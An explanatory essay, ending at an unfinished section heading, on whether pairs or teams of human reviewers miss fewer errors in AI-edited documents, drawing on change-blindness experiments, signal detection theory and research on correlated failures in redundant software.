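# Do team reviews reduce human miss rates for AI outputs?

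## Missed changes, missed errors and the case for a second reviewer

People who check AI outputs before anyone relies on them miss some of the errors, so organisations often add a second reviewer or a panel. One argument for doing so comes from psychology experiments in which pairs and teams missed fewer visual changes than people working alone.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to regroup an expense report by category. The new version is tidy, and the analyst reads it through and approves it without noticing that a travel cost of £2,400 has become £4,200. A client notices the error two weeks later, and the analyst's manager proposes that two people read every AI-edited document.

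Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) real documents from 52 professional fields. One was an accounting ledger, which the models had to split into separate files by expense category and then merge back into one. A perfect editor would return the original, so any difference in content counted as damage. After 20 such edits in a row, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Most rounds left a document nearly intact, and about 80 percent of the loss came from a few bad rounds, each lowering the score by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing section may leave a visible gap, but a wrong number looks like any other, so the strongest models' errors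 are harder for a reviewer to catch.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges that twenty unchecked edits in a row is a severe test, and adds that working products can reduce the damage with verification steps. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. The analyst's case is closer to a single edit and its reversal, where the three best models had a bad round in 6 to 14 percent of runs.

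Changes to images can also go unnoticed. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how Rhiannon Morgan discovered that AI editing had removed the signs of a rare skin condition from a workplace photograph. Morgan knew the face, but a reviewer who knew neither her nor the original photograph would have had no reason to object.

It is harder to say how often reviewers miss such errors, because unnoticed errors go unrecorded. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey in which 62 percent of finance professionals believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Nearly half of that group chose "probably, but no one noticed". The survey measured beliefs rather than counting errors, and Macabacus, the company behind it, polled users of the software it sells to the industry.

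### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change when a blink, flicker, cut or glance away hides the moment it happens. The change is obvious once someone points it out. Normally, a change produces a small signal of movement that draws attention to the spot. When something masks that signal, the viewer has to search for the change.

The standard demonstration is the flicker task, which Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, built as follows:

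1. A photograph of an everyday scene appears for 240 milliseconds.
2. A blank grey screen replaces it for 80 milliseconds.
3. An altered version of the photograph appears for 240 milliseconds. An object has vanished, moved or changed colour.
4. Another blank follows, and the cycle repeats until the viewer presses a key or 60 seconds have passed.

In the main experiment, each version appeared twice before the switch, which made little difference to the results. Viewers then had to say what had changed and where, so guessing did not help. They knew a change was coming and had practised on six examples.

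Viewers were still slow to find the changes. The researchers had asked five other people to describe each scene. Viewers took an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find changes to objects that at least three of those people mentioned, and 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find changes to things that none of them mentioned, although the unmentioned changes covered a larger area. A few pictures needed more than 80 alternations. With the blanks removed, viewers found both kinds of change in 1.4 alternations, under a second. They were also much faster when a word named the right object beforehand, so poor visibility was not the obstacle.

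One altered digit in a long table counts as an unmentioned change, because nobody describing the expense report would bring up that digit. The gap between the analyst's views of the two versions is also much longer than 80 milliseconds.

Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, breaks the search for a change into steps. The viewer loads an item into short-term visual memory, holds it there while the screen is blank, compares it with what appears next and, if nothing differs, moves on to another item. If any step fails, the viewer misses the change. On this account, people see a change only where they are focusing their attention. Attention may not be enough, however. Simons and Rensink (2005), in the review *Change blindness*, point out that people often miss changes even to the object they are attending to, particularly when they do not expect a change. George and Flombaum (2026),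 in *Attention in crisis*, dispute the attention explanation, though not the misses themselves. They argue from three experiments and a simulation that the way the visual system pools information can explain the limits in the flicker task without assuming that attention is limited.

Change blindness also occurs away from screens. In an experiment published in 1998, a researcher carrying a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. Hidden by the door, the researcher changed places with one of the carriers, who continued the conversation. The replacement wore different clothes, had a different voice and differed in height by about five centimetres. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the change, and all seven were students of about the researchers' age. The researchers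 then repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers, this time only with students, and 4 of 12 noticed. One student who missed the switch said she had just seen a construction worker and had not taken in any details. The samples were tiny, and the pedestrians had no reason to expect a switch. But her explanation fits much of document review, in which a reader registers "a table of travel costs" and moves on.

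According to Simons and Rensink, most people firmly believe they would notice changes this large. A reviewer's confidence that they read a document carefully is therefore weak evidence that the document is sound.

Inattentional blindness is a related failure in which people miss something in plain view because they are paying attention to something else. In the best-known example, viewers of a film count the basketball passes made by a team in white while a woman in a gorilla suit walks into the scene, thumps her chest and leaves after nine seconds. Half of the viewers missed her, according to Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness*. Unlike a change, the gorilla can be noticed without comparing the scene to an earlier one. Rensink notes that inattentional blindness disappears once people suspect that the extra item will matter, while much change blindness persists despite explicit instructions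 and practice.

How the manager should respond depends on why the analyst missed the change. If the analyst was checking the layout and never thought about the numbers, telling them to check the numbers might be enough. If they were looking for altered figures but couldn't keep enough of the old report in mind to spot one, they need some other kind of help.

### Misses, false alarms and the readiness to object

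A reviewer's decision to pass or reject a document has four possible outcomes. Reporting a real error is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Objecting to a sound document is a false alarm, and passing a sound document is a correct rejection, because the reviewer rejects the idea that it contains an error. The miss rate is the share of real errors that reviewers don't report, or one minus the hit rate.

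Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, separates two influences on these numbers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty documents from sound ones, and the decision criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. A reviewer with a liberal criterion objects on slight suspicion, and so misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people adjust their criterion according to how serious each kind of mistake would be for them. In one of its experiments, an extra line flashed up while people were judging the arms of a cross. Nearly two thirds of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual could then name the side on which the line had appeared, compared with the half expected from guessing. Some people who report nothing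 therefore have some evidence, but not enough to meet their criterion.

Langer and colleagues have carried this framework over to the people who oversee AI systems: Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the finding of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. An invented example shows why that is useful. Of 100 AI-edited documents, 20 contain an error and 80 are sound. Three reviewers could produce these results:

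| | Cautious reviewer | Suspicious reviewer | Sharp-eyed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 faulty documents) | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Misses | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms (of 80 sound documents) | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The last row gives d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of sensitivity. It is calculated by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracting the false-alarm position from the hit position. The cautious reviewer's hit rate of 60 percent converts to 0.25 and the false-alarm rate of 5 percent to −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. This simple formula assumes that the evidence from faulty documents and the evidence from sound ones follow bell curves of equal width.

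The suspicious reviewer misses half as many errors as the cautious one but is no better at telling faulty documents from sound ones. The whole reduction comes from objecting more often, which also holds up eight more sound documents. The sharp-eyed reviewer achieves the same reduction without holding up those extra documents. The miss rate alone cannot distinguish these two reviewers, and it would be perfect for a reviewer who rejected every document unread. A reviewer can even miss fewer errors while being worse at detecting them. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives an example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The miss rate is again 20 percent, but d′ is only 1.1, well below that of the cautious reviewer, who misses 40 percent.

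Adding a second person can shift the criterion in this way. If the firm holds back a document whenever either reader objects, every document, faulty or sound, has two chances of drawing an objection. Misses will tend to fall and false alarms to rise, even if each reader is no better than the analyst alone at telling faulty documents from sound ones.

### The argument and what it needs

The manager's proposal, with the psychology behind it, comes to three premises and a conclusion:

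1. Individuals miss changes.
2. Teams miss fewer changes than individuals do.
3. Reviewing AI outputs is enough like detecting changes.
4. So teams should review AI outputs.

It is well established that individuals miss changes, but the flicker task mostly shows that they are slow to notice them, since viewers eventually found nearly all of the changes. Slow viewers miss a change if they stop looking before they find it. Applying this result to reviewers therefore assumes that they run out of time or patience before they have compared everything, which is easy to accept for a long report with a deadline. It also assumes that something hides the moment of change, and reviewers who read a finished document never see that moment.

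The claim about teams rests on experiments such as the one in Kawachi and Kawachi (2026), *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, where pairs became both more sensitive to changes and more willing to report them. The premise holds only if some of the gain remains after accounting for this greater willingness to report. Because two people put in twice the working time of one, a fair comparison may be between a team and two people working separately, or one person given twice as long. A second reviewer also doesn't help with errors that both people overlook.

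The main doubt is whether reviewing AI outputs is enough like detecting changes. The comparison requires that the reviewer has an original and that the errors are departures from it. The expense report meets both conditions, but an answer that an AI system writes from scratch has no original, so the reviewer must check it against outside sources or general knowledge. Even where an original exists, the mental task may differ. Simons and Rensink distinguish seeing a change as it happens from working out later that something is different, which may draw on long-term memory. They describe people who watched a photograph for 12 seconds while a building faded out of it. Many didn't see the change and realised the building had gone only when the first picture came back. Document review is more like that later realisation than the flicker task, and AI errors may also be rarer and more plausible than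 the changes in laboratory pictures.

The conclusion depends on a second reader being worth the cost compared with the alternatives, which no experiment on change detection can show. Randall reports that in the Macabacus survey, 27 percent of respondents said mandatory human review would give them more confidence in AI-generated content, and another 27 percent preferred a full record of what the AI had changed. For the analyst's report, the record looks like the better option because it would point straight to the place where £2,400 became £4,200, roughly as removing the blanks revealed the change in the flickering photographs. The record would not help with a text that never had an earlier version.

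## Do pairs and teams notice more changes than individuals?

In the few experiments that have compared them, pairs and teams noticed more changes than individuals did. The most detailed figures come from Kawachi and Kawachi, psychologists at Tohoku University. Their pairs noticed 70 percent of the changes in a set of flickering photographs, while the same people answering alone noticed 53 percent. False alarms stayed at about 1 percent. This gives some support for having two people read every AI-edited document, although two people who never spoke to each other might have done just as well in much less time.

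### The experiment with 22 pairs of friends

The researchers recruited 44 people, with an average age of 19, as 22 pairs of same-sex friends. The friends sat side by side, each at their own screen. They could see each other, but a partition hid the other person's screen. Each trial went as follows:

1. Both screens alternated between two versions of a scene, with a grey blank after each. Every picture and every blank lasted 250 milliseconds, and the whole sequence took about seven seconds.
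2. Each person privately judged whether the scene had changed, on a scale from 1 (certainly no change) to 6 (certainly a change).
3. The screens displayed both answers. The friends talked freely, then gave a joint answer on the same scale.
4. The screens displayed the results of the individual and joint choices.

Each pair saw 96 scenes. In 48 of them one version contained an extra object, and in the other 48 nothing changed. The pictures came from a database that records how long viewers usually take to find each change. The researchers picked the changes that viewers found fastest, with average times between 1.7 and 17.9 seconds.

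The pictures stopped after seven seconds, unlike in the usual flicker task, and anyone who had not found the change by then missed it. This makes the experiment a better model of review under a deadline.

| | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Miss rate | 46.8% | 29.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Changes noticed, of 48 | 25.5 | 33.7 |
| False alarms, in 48 unchanged scenes | 0.4 | 0.5 |

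Pairs missed about 14 of the 48 changes, over a third fewer than the 22 or 23 that one person missed. Participants didn't have to say what had changed, so a lucky guess counted as a hit. But they probably guessed rarely, because frequent guessing would have produced many false alarms and they raised hardly any.

### Better detection or a greater readiness to report?

A pair could miss fewer changes simply by answering "change" more often. Based on the averages in the table, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.4 for one person and 2.8 for a pair. Someone with a d′ of 2.4 could also reach the pairs' hit rate of 70.3 percent by answering "change" more often, but the bell-curve model predicts that their false-alarm rate would rise to about 2.8 percent. That would be about 30 false alarms over the 1,056 unchanged scenes that the 22 pairs judged, whereas the pairs raised about 12. So most of the improvement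 seems to come from better detection.

This is a rough calculation from group averages, and it relies on the bell curves. The researchers could not check that assumption for most participants, because 40 of the 44 individuals and 18 of the 22 pairs left parts of the six-point scale unused. For their main analysis they chose a measure called A′, which does not need the assumption. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

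A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

Guessing gives an A′ of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The researchers also compared each pair with its own better member. This is a harder test than the comparison in the table, because a pair could beat the average individual just by adopting the answers of whichever friend was better at the task. Pairs had an average A′ of 0.918, and the better members 0.889. When false alarms are this rare, an A′ of 0.889 corresponds to a hit rate of about 58 percent, so the pairs' lead over their better members was closer to 12 percentage points than 17. The average lead was 2.8 times its standard deviation across pairs, so at most two of the 22 pairs can have failed to beat their better member.

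A firm could respond to missed errors by giving all the checking to its best reviewer. In this experiment, a pair did better than that, provided both friends had looked at the scene.

The evidence for a change in the decision criterion is weaker. The researchers measured the criterion with B″, a companion to A′:

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

Higher values of B″ mean a more cautious observer, and the maximum is 1. The better members averaged 0.897 and the pairs 0.845, so both were very cautious. The pairs were slightly less so, and the difference was statistically significant. However, B″ falls a little when the hit rate rises from 58 to 70 percent, even if the number of false alarms stays the same. The rest of the fall depends on a handful of false alarms, since all the pairs together made only about a dozen. In a setting with more tempting false leads, such as an AI-written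 report full of unfamiliar but correct figures, greater readiness to report could produce many more false alarms than it did here.

### Answering twice without a partner

The joint answer was also each friend's second answer to the same scene, so people might have improved just by thinking again. To test this, the researchers ran the task with 26 new participants who worked alone. After giving a first answer, each person waited 15 seconds, roughly as long as the friends had usually talked. They then saw their first answer on the screen and answered again, either keeping or changing it.

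Thinking again did not help. The hit rate fell from 56.3 to 55.1 percent and the false-alarm rate from 6.5 to 5.0 percent. Neither A′ nor B″ changed significantly. By another measure of the criterion, people became more cautious the second time, whereas pairs became less cautious.

The people in this control experiment raised about seven times as many false alarms on their first answers as the friends had on their private ones, although both groups saw the same pictures under the same instructions. The friends may have taken more care because their partner was about to see their answer. The researchers acknowledge that another person's presence can help or hinder performance, and the control experiment did not test for this.

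People also couldn't look at the pictures again before giving their second answer, so they could only reconsider what they remembered, whereas a reviewer working alone can reread the document.

One person given as much working time as a pair might well have found as many changes. Each member of a pair spent seven seconds looking at a scene and about 15 discussing it, which adds up to about 44 seconds of work per pair, compared with seven for a person working alone, not counting the time spent entering answers. Every picture in the set had an average search time below 18 seconds in the database, so one person who watched the flicker for all 44 seconds would probably have found most of the changes. No one in the 2026 experiment could do this, so the pairs' advantage may partly reflect the seven-second limit.

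### What two separate observers would have found

In a pooled pair, two people work separately and someone merges their findings afterwards without discussion. This is the natural benchmark for a pair that talks, because it includes the benefit of a second observer without the conversation.

Suppose that two people each miss 46.8 percent of changes, that their misses are independent, and that the merged report includes every change that either of them saw. The merged report then misses a change only when both people do, which happens in 0.468 × 0.468 = 21.9 percent of cases. Its hit rate is

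1 − 0.468² = 0.781

The pairs in the experiment had a hit rate of 0.703. They noticed 8 extra changes out of 48, about two thirds of the 12 that this simple model predicts. Differences in skill between participants hardly affect the prediction. Even if every person had brought a friend of exactly equal ability, the predicted hit rate would still be about 0.77.

The shortfall may have arisen because the friends tended to miss the same changes, which would have left fewer for the second person to add. Or one friend may have seen a change, but the pair still answered "no change".

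If shared misses explain the whole shortfall, both friends must have missed 29.7 percent of the changes, compared with the 21.9 percent expected from independent misses. The correlation between their misses would then be (0.297 − 0.219) / (0.468 × 0.532), or about 0.31. A correlation of 0 would mean that one friend's miss says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 that they always miss the same changes. If lost sightings explain the whole shortfall, the misses were independent, and pairs failed to report about one in six of the changes that only one friend had seen. The following figures are calculations from the group averages:

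| | If misses were independent | If misses had a correlation of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both friends saw the change | 28% | 36% |
| Only one friend saw it | 50% | 34% |
| Neither friend saw it | 22% | 30% |
| Share of one-person sightings the pair must report to reach 70.3% | 84% | 100% |

The second column assumes that pairs reported every change either friend saw. When the researchers compared possible rules with the actual answers, they found that pairs did not simply do this. Pairs probably left out some changes that one friend had seen, in which case the true correlation is likely below 0.31. It could be higher only if talking also helped pairs report changes that neither friend had reported alone, for example when both faintly suspected a change in the same corner of the picture.

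Some overlap is likely because some changes are harder than others for everyone. In *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing* (Attwood, Kennard and colleagues, 2018), people briefly viewed two similar ancient artefacts one after the other, either as real objects or on a screen. Across 12 pairs of artefacts, they missed the change 45 percent of the time on average, close to the 47 percent in the Japanese experiment. The miss rate ranged from 5 percent for the easiest pair of artefacts to 83 percent for the hardest.

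If two of these viewers, chosen at random, looked at each pair of artefacts separately, the miss rates for the 12 pairs imply that both would miss the change about 29 percent of the time. If all the changes had been equally hard, both would miss it about a fifth of the time. Differences in difficulty alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.3 between the viewers' misses, even if they had no contact. The flickering photographs also varied in difficulty. People usually find some of the changes in under two seconds, while others take them more than twice the seven seconds available. It is therefore optimistic to assume that the friends' misses were independent, and 0.781 is better read as an upper limit for a pooled pair than as a forecast.

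Conversation may still have led pairs to leave out real changes that one friend had seen, because it can filter out true sightings as well as false alarms. The friends' private answers contained about 19 false alarms in total. Pooled pairs would have reported nearly all of them, while the pairs who talked reported about 12. If misses were independent, the pairs who talked avoided about seven false alarms but left out about 80 real changes that one friend had seen. The more the friends' misses overlapped, the fewer real changes the pairs left out.

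That would be a bad trade for the firm with the expense report. Looking up a figure that turns out to be correct takes a minute, whereas the £4,200 travel cost went unnoticed for two weeks, until a client found it. The firm could have each reader write down every suspicion before they talk, and then check every item on the lists against the original.

### Does it help to talk?

Other experiments suggest that communication helps, at least while people are still searching. Knott, Nelson and colleagues (2007), in *Do You See What I See?*, were interested in military command and control, where teams watch busy displays. They gave a flicker task at two levels of difficulty to individuals, pairs who could communicate and pairs who could not, and recorded speed, accuracy and eye movements. The pairs who communicated detected changes more efficiently than the individuals or the silent pairs. The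 three groups also scanned the pictures differently, so talking may have influenced where people looked.

The efficient pairs were nonetheless "just as blind to no change" as the others. This ambiguous phrase probably means that communication did not help people recognise when a picture had stayed the same. That would matter in document review, where most passages are sound and reviewers have to decide when to stop looking.

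Nelson also co-authored the most direct study of teams, *Individual and team susceptibility to change blindness* (Tollner-Burngasser, Riley and Nelson, 2010). It found that people noticed more changes in teams than alone and that communication contributed to the advantage. Teams still missed changes, and Blum (2021) cites the study for the point that team members tend to be blind to the same items. The two findings are compatible because a team can notice more changes than any of its members and still miss the ones that are hard for all of them.

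These results do not contradict the calculation for the friends, because the conversations came at different times. Partners who talk during the search can tell each other which parts of the picture they have already covered. The friends in the 2026 experiment could talk only after the pictures had disappeared, when a conversation could affect their reports but could no longer help them see more.

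Talking after the event can still improve a joint answer if the person who is right sounds more certain than the person who is wrong. Participants in the 2026 study reported high confidence when they had spotted an obvious change, whether they were weak or strong at the task overall, and their confidence often persuaded their partner. Kawachi and Kawachi suggest this may explain how a pair can benefit from a member who usually notices fewer changes.

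In other tasks, a weak partner can make a pair perform worse. When people choose which of two faint patterns has the stronger contrast, both answers feel alike, and a confident partner may be wrong. Pairs in such tasks typically improve only if their members are about equally good. One experiment in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* made the members unequal by adding visual noise to what one of them saw. The pairs did worse than their better member in one of two communication conditions and no worse in the other.

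Checking an AI edit against its original resembles the first kind of task. A reader who spots the altered travel cost can point to it, and the other reader can confirm it in seconds, which the friends could not do once their pictures were gone. Judging whether an AI-written summary fairly represents a long contract is more like comparing the faint patterns. A reader may feel sure that the summary is fair without having anything to point to, and a colleague with well-founded doubts may give in.

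### Does the advantage hold for other tasks and other pairs?

The pair advantage extends beyond photographs. In 2025 Kawachi and Kawachi had asked the same question using much simpler images, Gabor patches (small, blurred patches of stripes). Pairs were again more sensitive than individuals and more willing to report that they had seen something. Earlier work by other researchers found that pairs also beat individuals at judging the contrast of such patches and at estimating numbers of dots. The result for photographs is unlikely to be a fluke, because it was consistent across pairs and fits these findings well.

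Other pairs may not gain as much as these did. The researchers chose same-sex friends to reduce the influence of gender stereotypes and social rank, but the second reader of a business report is often the first reader's boss. A junior analyst who notices an odd figure may not press the point after a manager has said the document is fine.

Friendship itself may have helped. In *What's in a Friendship?*, pairs searched pictures of crowded shelves for up to two targets among 82 household and office objects. Some people worked with a friend and others with a stranger, and a screen blocked half of the pairs from seeing each other. The review *An action-observation method for studying social perception* reports that friends generally worked together more efficiently than strangers when they could see each other. The 2026 participants were friends who could see each other, unlike two colleagues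 who barely know each other and exchange comments on a shared file. The shelf study measured efficiency, not miss rates, so we can't tell from it how much of the 17-point gain such colleagues would lose.

The participants also knew that changes were likely. Half of the scenes contained one, so a person who had seen none in the first ten had good reason to look harder at the eleventh. AI outputs may contain errors far less often. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If both members of a pair come to expect documents without errors, both will miss more, and the experiment didn't measure how much a second person would add in that case.

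Every change was an object that appeared and disappeared in an everyday scene, so participants did not have to notice an altered digit, a missing "not" or an invented reference. Anyone who looked in the right place could see the object, but spotting an error in a document may require knowledge that only one reader has. Two reviewers with different expertise might therefore gain more from each other than the friends did, and two with the same gaps in their knowledge might gain less.

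Finally, the researchers used a single procedure throughout. Each friend looked at the whole scene and committed to an answer before seeing their partner's answer or discussing it. In many firms, the second reader instead receives a document that already carries the first reader's comments or approval, or each reader takes half of the pages. The 2026 experiment did not test either arrangement, so the 17-point gain applies only to pairs in which both people have inspected everything themselves. A manager who asks a second person to sign off on what the analyst has already approved has no reason to expect the same improvement.

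## Why two reviewers often miss the same error

Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors in AI-edited documents. If two reviewers inspect everything and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. A third reviewer would cut it to 2.7 percent under the same conditions.

A firm can keep its reviewers from seeing each other's findings, but that does not make their misses statistically independent. Some errors are harder to find than others, as with the changes in the flickering photographs, so both reviewers may miss the same ones.

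### The formula for shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, so that the versions would rarely fail on the same inputs. The same mathematics applies to reviewers, with errors in place of inputs and misses in place of failures.

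Imagine a large pool of reviewers, and give each error a difficulty q, which is the share of the pool who would miss it.

1. Pick two reviewers at random and have them work separately. The chance that both miss an error of difficulty q is q × q.
2. The pair's miss rate is therefore the average of q² over all the errors.
3. Call the average difficulty m. This is also the miss rate of a single reviewer. The variance of q, which measures how much difficulty differs from one error to the next, is the average of (q − m)². Multiplying this out gives the average of q² minus m².
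4. Rearranging gives the formula:

chance that both miss = m² + variance of q

If reviewers miss a share m of errors on average, the simple arithmetic puts a pair's miss rate at m². It leaves out the variance in miss rates from one error to another. Because variance is never negative, pairs from the same pool miss at least m² of errors on average, and exactly m² only if every error is equally hard. For reviewers who each miss 30 percent, the pair's miss rate could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all errors are equally hard, to 30 percent, if everyone misses the same errors.

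Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 percent chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 percent of tosses instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but they share the same conditions, as two reviewers share the same document.

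The gap can be much larger than one percentage point. Suppose a reviewer has a 5 percent chance of missing each of 80 easy errors and an 85 percent chance of missing each of 20 hard ones. The average miss rate, m, is then 0.21, and the variance is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.21)² + 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.21)², or 0.102, more than twice the m² of 0.044.

| Reviewers | Easy errors that all of them miss | Hard errors that all of them miss | Total, per 100 errors | Total if misses were independent |
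|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

The first reviewer catches nearly all the easy errors, so 17 of the 21 that remain are hard. The second reviewer is just as good as the first, but misses about 70 percent of those 21. It would take ten reviewers to reach the miss rate that two would achieve if their misses were independent.

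Even excellent reviewers can miss the same errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on only about two inputs in 10,000, but its failures are concentrated in about 1 percent of the inputs. A majority vote among five such programs would fail about 100 times less often than one program. If the failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

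Experiments can test whether difficulty varies enough to matter. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and had strict instructions not to discuss the project with each other.

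This produced 27 programs, each of which passed 200 random tests before the main experiment. The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99 percent of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 such tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, although even one such test would be unlikely if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

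The formula gives an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair can do much better or much worse. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and a California program failed all of the same tests, though it failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall. Another California program failed 260 tests, none of which any Virginia program failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers at a computer's limited precision. More than one student covered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

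The researchers cautioned that their result came from one small programming problem and might not extend to others. Writing a faulty program is also different from overlooking a fault in someone else's work. But people who had never discussed the problem made the same mistakes. Two reviewers with similar training could also share a misconception that makes the same wrong statement look right to both.

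### Slips and hard-to-see errors

Visual search experiments are closer to reviewing. They test whether people miss a target by bad luck or because the target is hard to find. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people looked for the letter T among Ls, and each arrangement of letters appeared twice. If misses are bad luck, the chance of missing the same target both times is the square of the chance of missing it once. Double misses will be more common than that if some targets are harder to find than others.

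Chance explains more shared misses than the programming experiment might suggest. According to *Errors in visual search* (2024), misses may be almost entirely random when targets are clearly visible. When targets are hard to see, people more often miss the same ones again. These experiments compared two attempts by the same person, but if even one person's misses of clearly visible targets are random, the misses of two different people should be too.

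The simple arithmetic may therefore be nearly right for some errors in AI outputs and badly wrong for others. If both readers of the expense report have the original, either can spot the change from £2,400 to £4,200 by comparing the two figures. A reader who misses it has probably skipped a line, and a second reader is unlikely to skip the same one, unless both are tired by that page. If neither has the original, £4,200 looks like an ordinary travel cost to both, and a third or fourth reader would probably miss the error too.

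### When errors are rare

The low-prevalence effect applies even to clearly visible targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students who searched for a T among similar-looking Ls. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate averaged 56 percentage points when half the displays contained a T, and 40 when only a tenth did. Students who searched longer before deciding there was no T were much more accurate when Ts were rare (correlation 0.79). Many misses seem to happen because people stop looking too soon.

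Errors in AI outputs could easily be this rare. For the best models in the study by Laban and colleagues, an edit and its reversal went badly wrong in only about a tenth of runs.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task to reduce misses, including having two people work together. Peltier and Becker report that neither working in pairs nor being forced to respond more slowly increased the detection of rare targets. The only successful change was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This also raised the number of false alarms, so it probably shifted people's decision criterion without improving their sensitivity.

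The discouraging result for pairs concerns people searching together, who may both stop too soon if they agree on when to stop. Two people who search separately and then merge their findings could still find more targets, depending on why each of them misses rare ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of these misses to wandering attention. Two people's minds are unlikely to wander at exactly the same places, so a separate second search should recover many of the missed targets.

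Two reviewers who miss errors independently would still miss more of them when errors are rare, because each reviewer would miss more. If each reviewer's miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the share of errors that both miss rises from 4 to 16 percent. A firm that adds a second reviewer because errors are rare and serious should therefore expect a higher miss rate than a trial with many planted errors would suggest.

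### Reviewers with different weaknesses

The formula assumes that both reviewers come from the same pool and find the same errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. In terms of reviewers A and B, the formula becomes:

chance that both miss = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance of the two difficulties

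The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer errors than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

Suppose one reader of the expense report compares every figure with the original, while the other judges whether each item is in a sensible category without looking at the original. Of 100 errors, 60 are easy for both readers, 20 are altered figures that are hard only for the reader judging categories, and 20 are items in the wrong category that are hard only for the reader comparing figures. If each reader again misses 5 percent of easy errors and 85 percent of hard ones, each alone still misses 21 errors, but together they miss fewer than two. If both readers found the same 20 errors hard, together they would miss almost 15.

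Real reviewers are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, and both will miss errors that neither method can find. But an experiment by the psychologists Corbett and Munneke suggests that choosing people with different weaknesses can help. The Association for Psychological Science describes it in *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*. Sixteen people with no security screening experience saw images of nine objects for half a second each and judged whether a target was present. The researchers combined the judgments of people who had worked separately. When they used a simple detection task to pair people whose patterns of judgment differed most, those pairs also did better at a separate task of detecting weapons.

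A firm could do something similar by giving its reviewers a few test documents with known errors and pairing people who miss different ones. The documents would need to contain a fair number of errors, because with only a handful, two people could miss different ones by chance.

Training reviewers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Two reviewers who learn the same checklist may each miss fewer errors but still both overlook anything that is not on it.

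### Do human and AI reviewers raise the same points?

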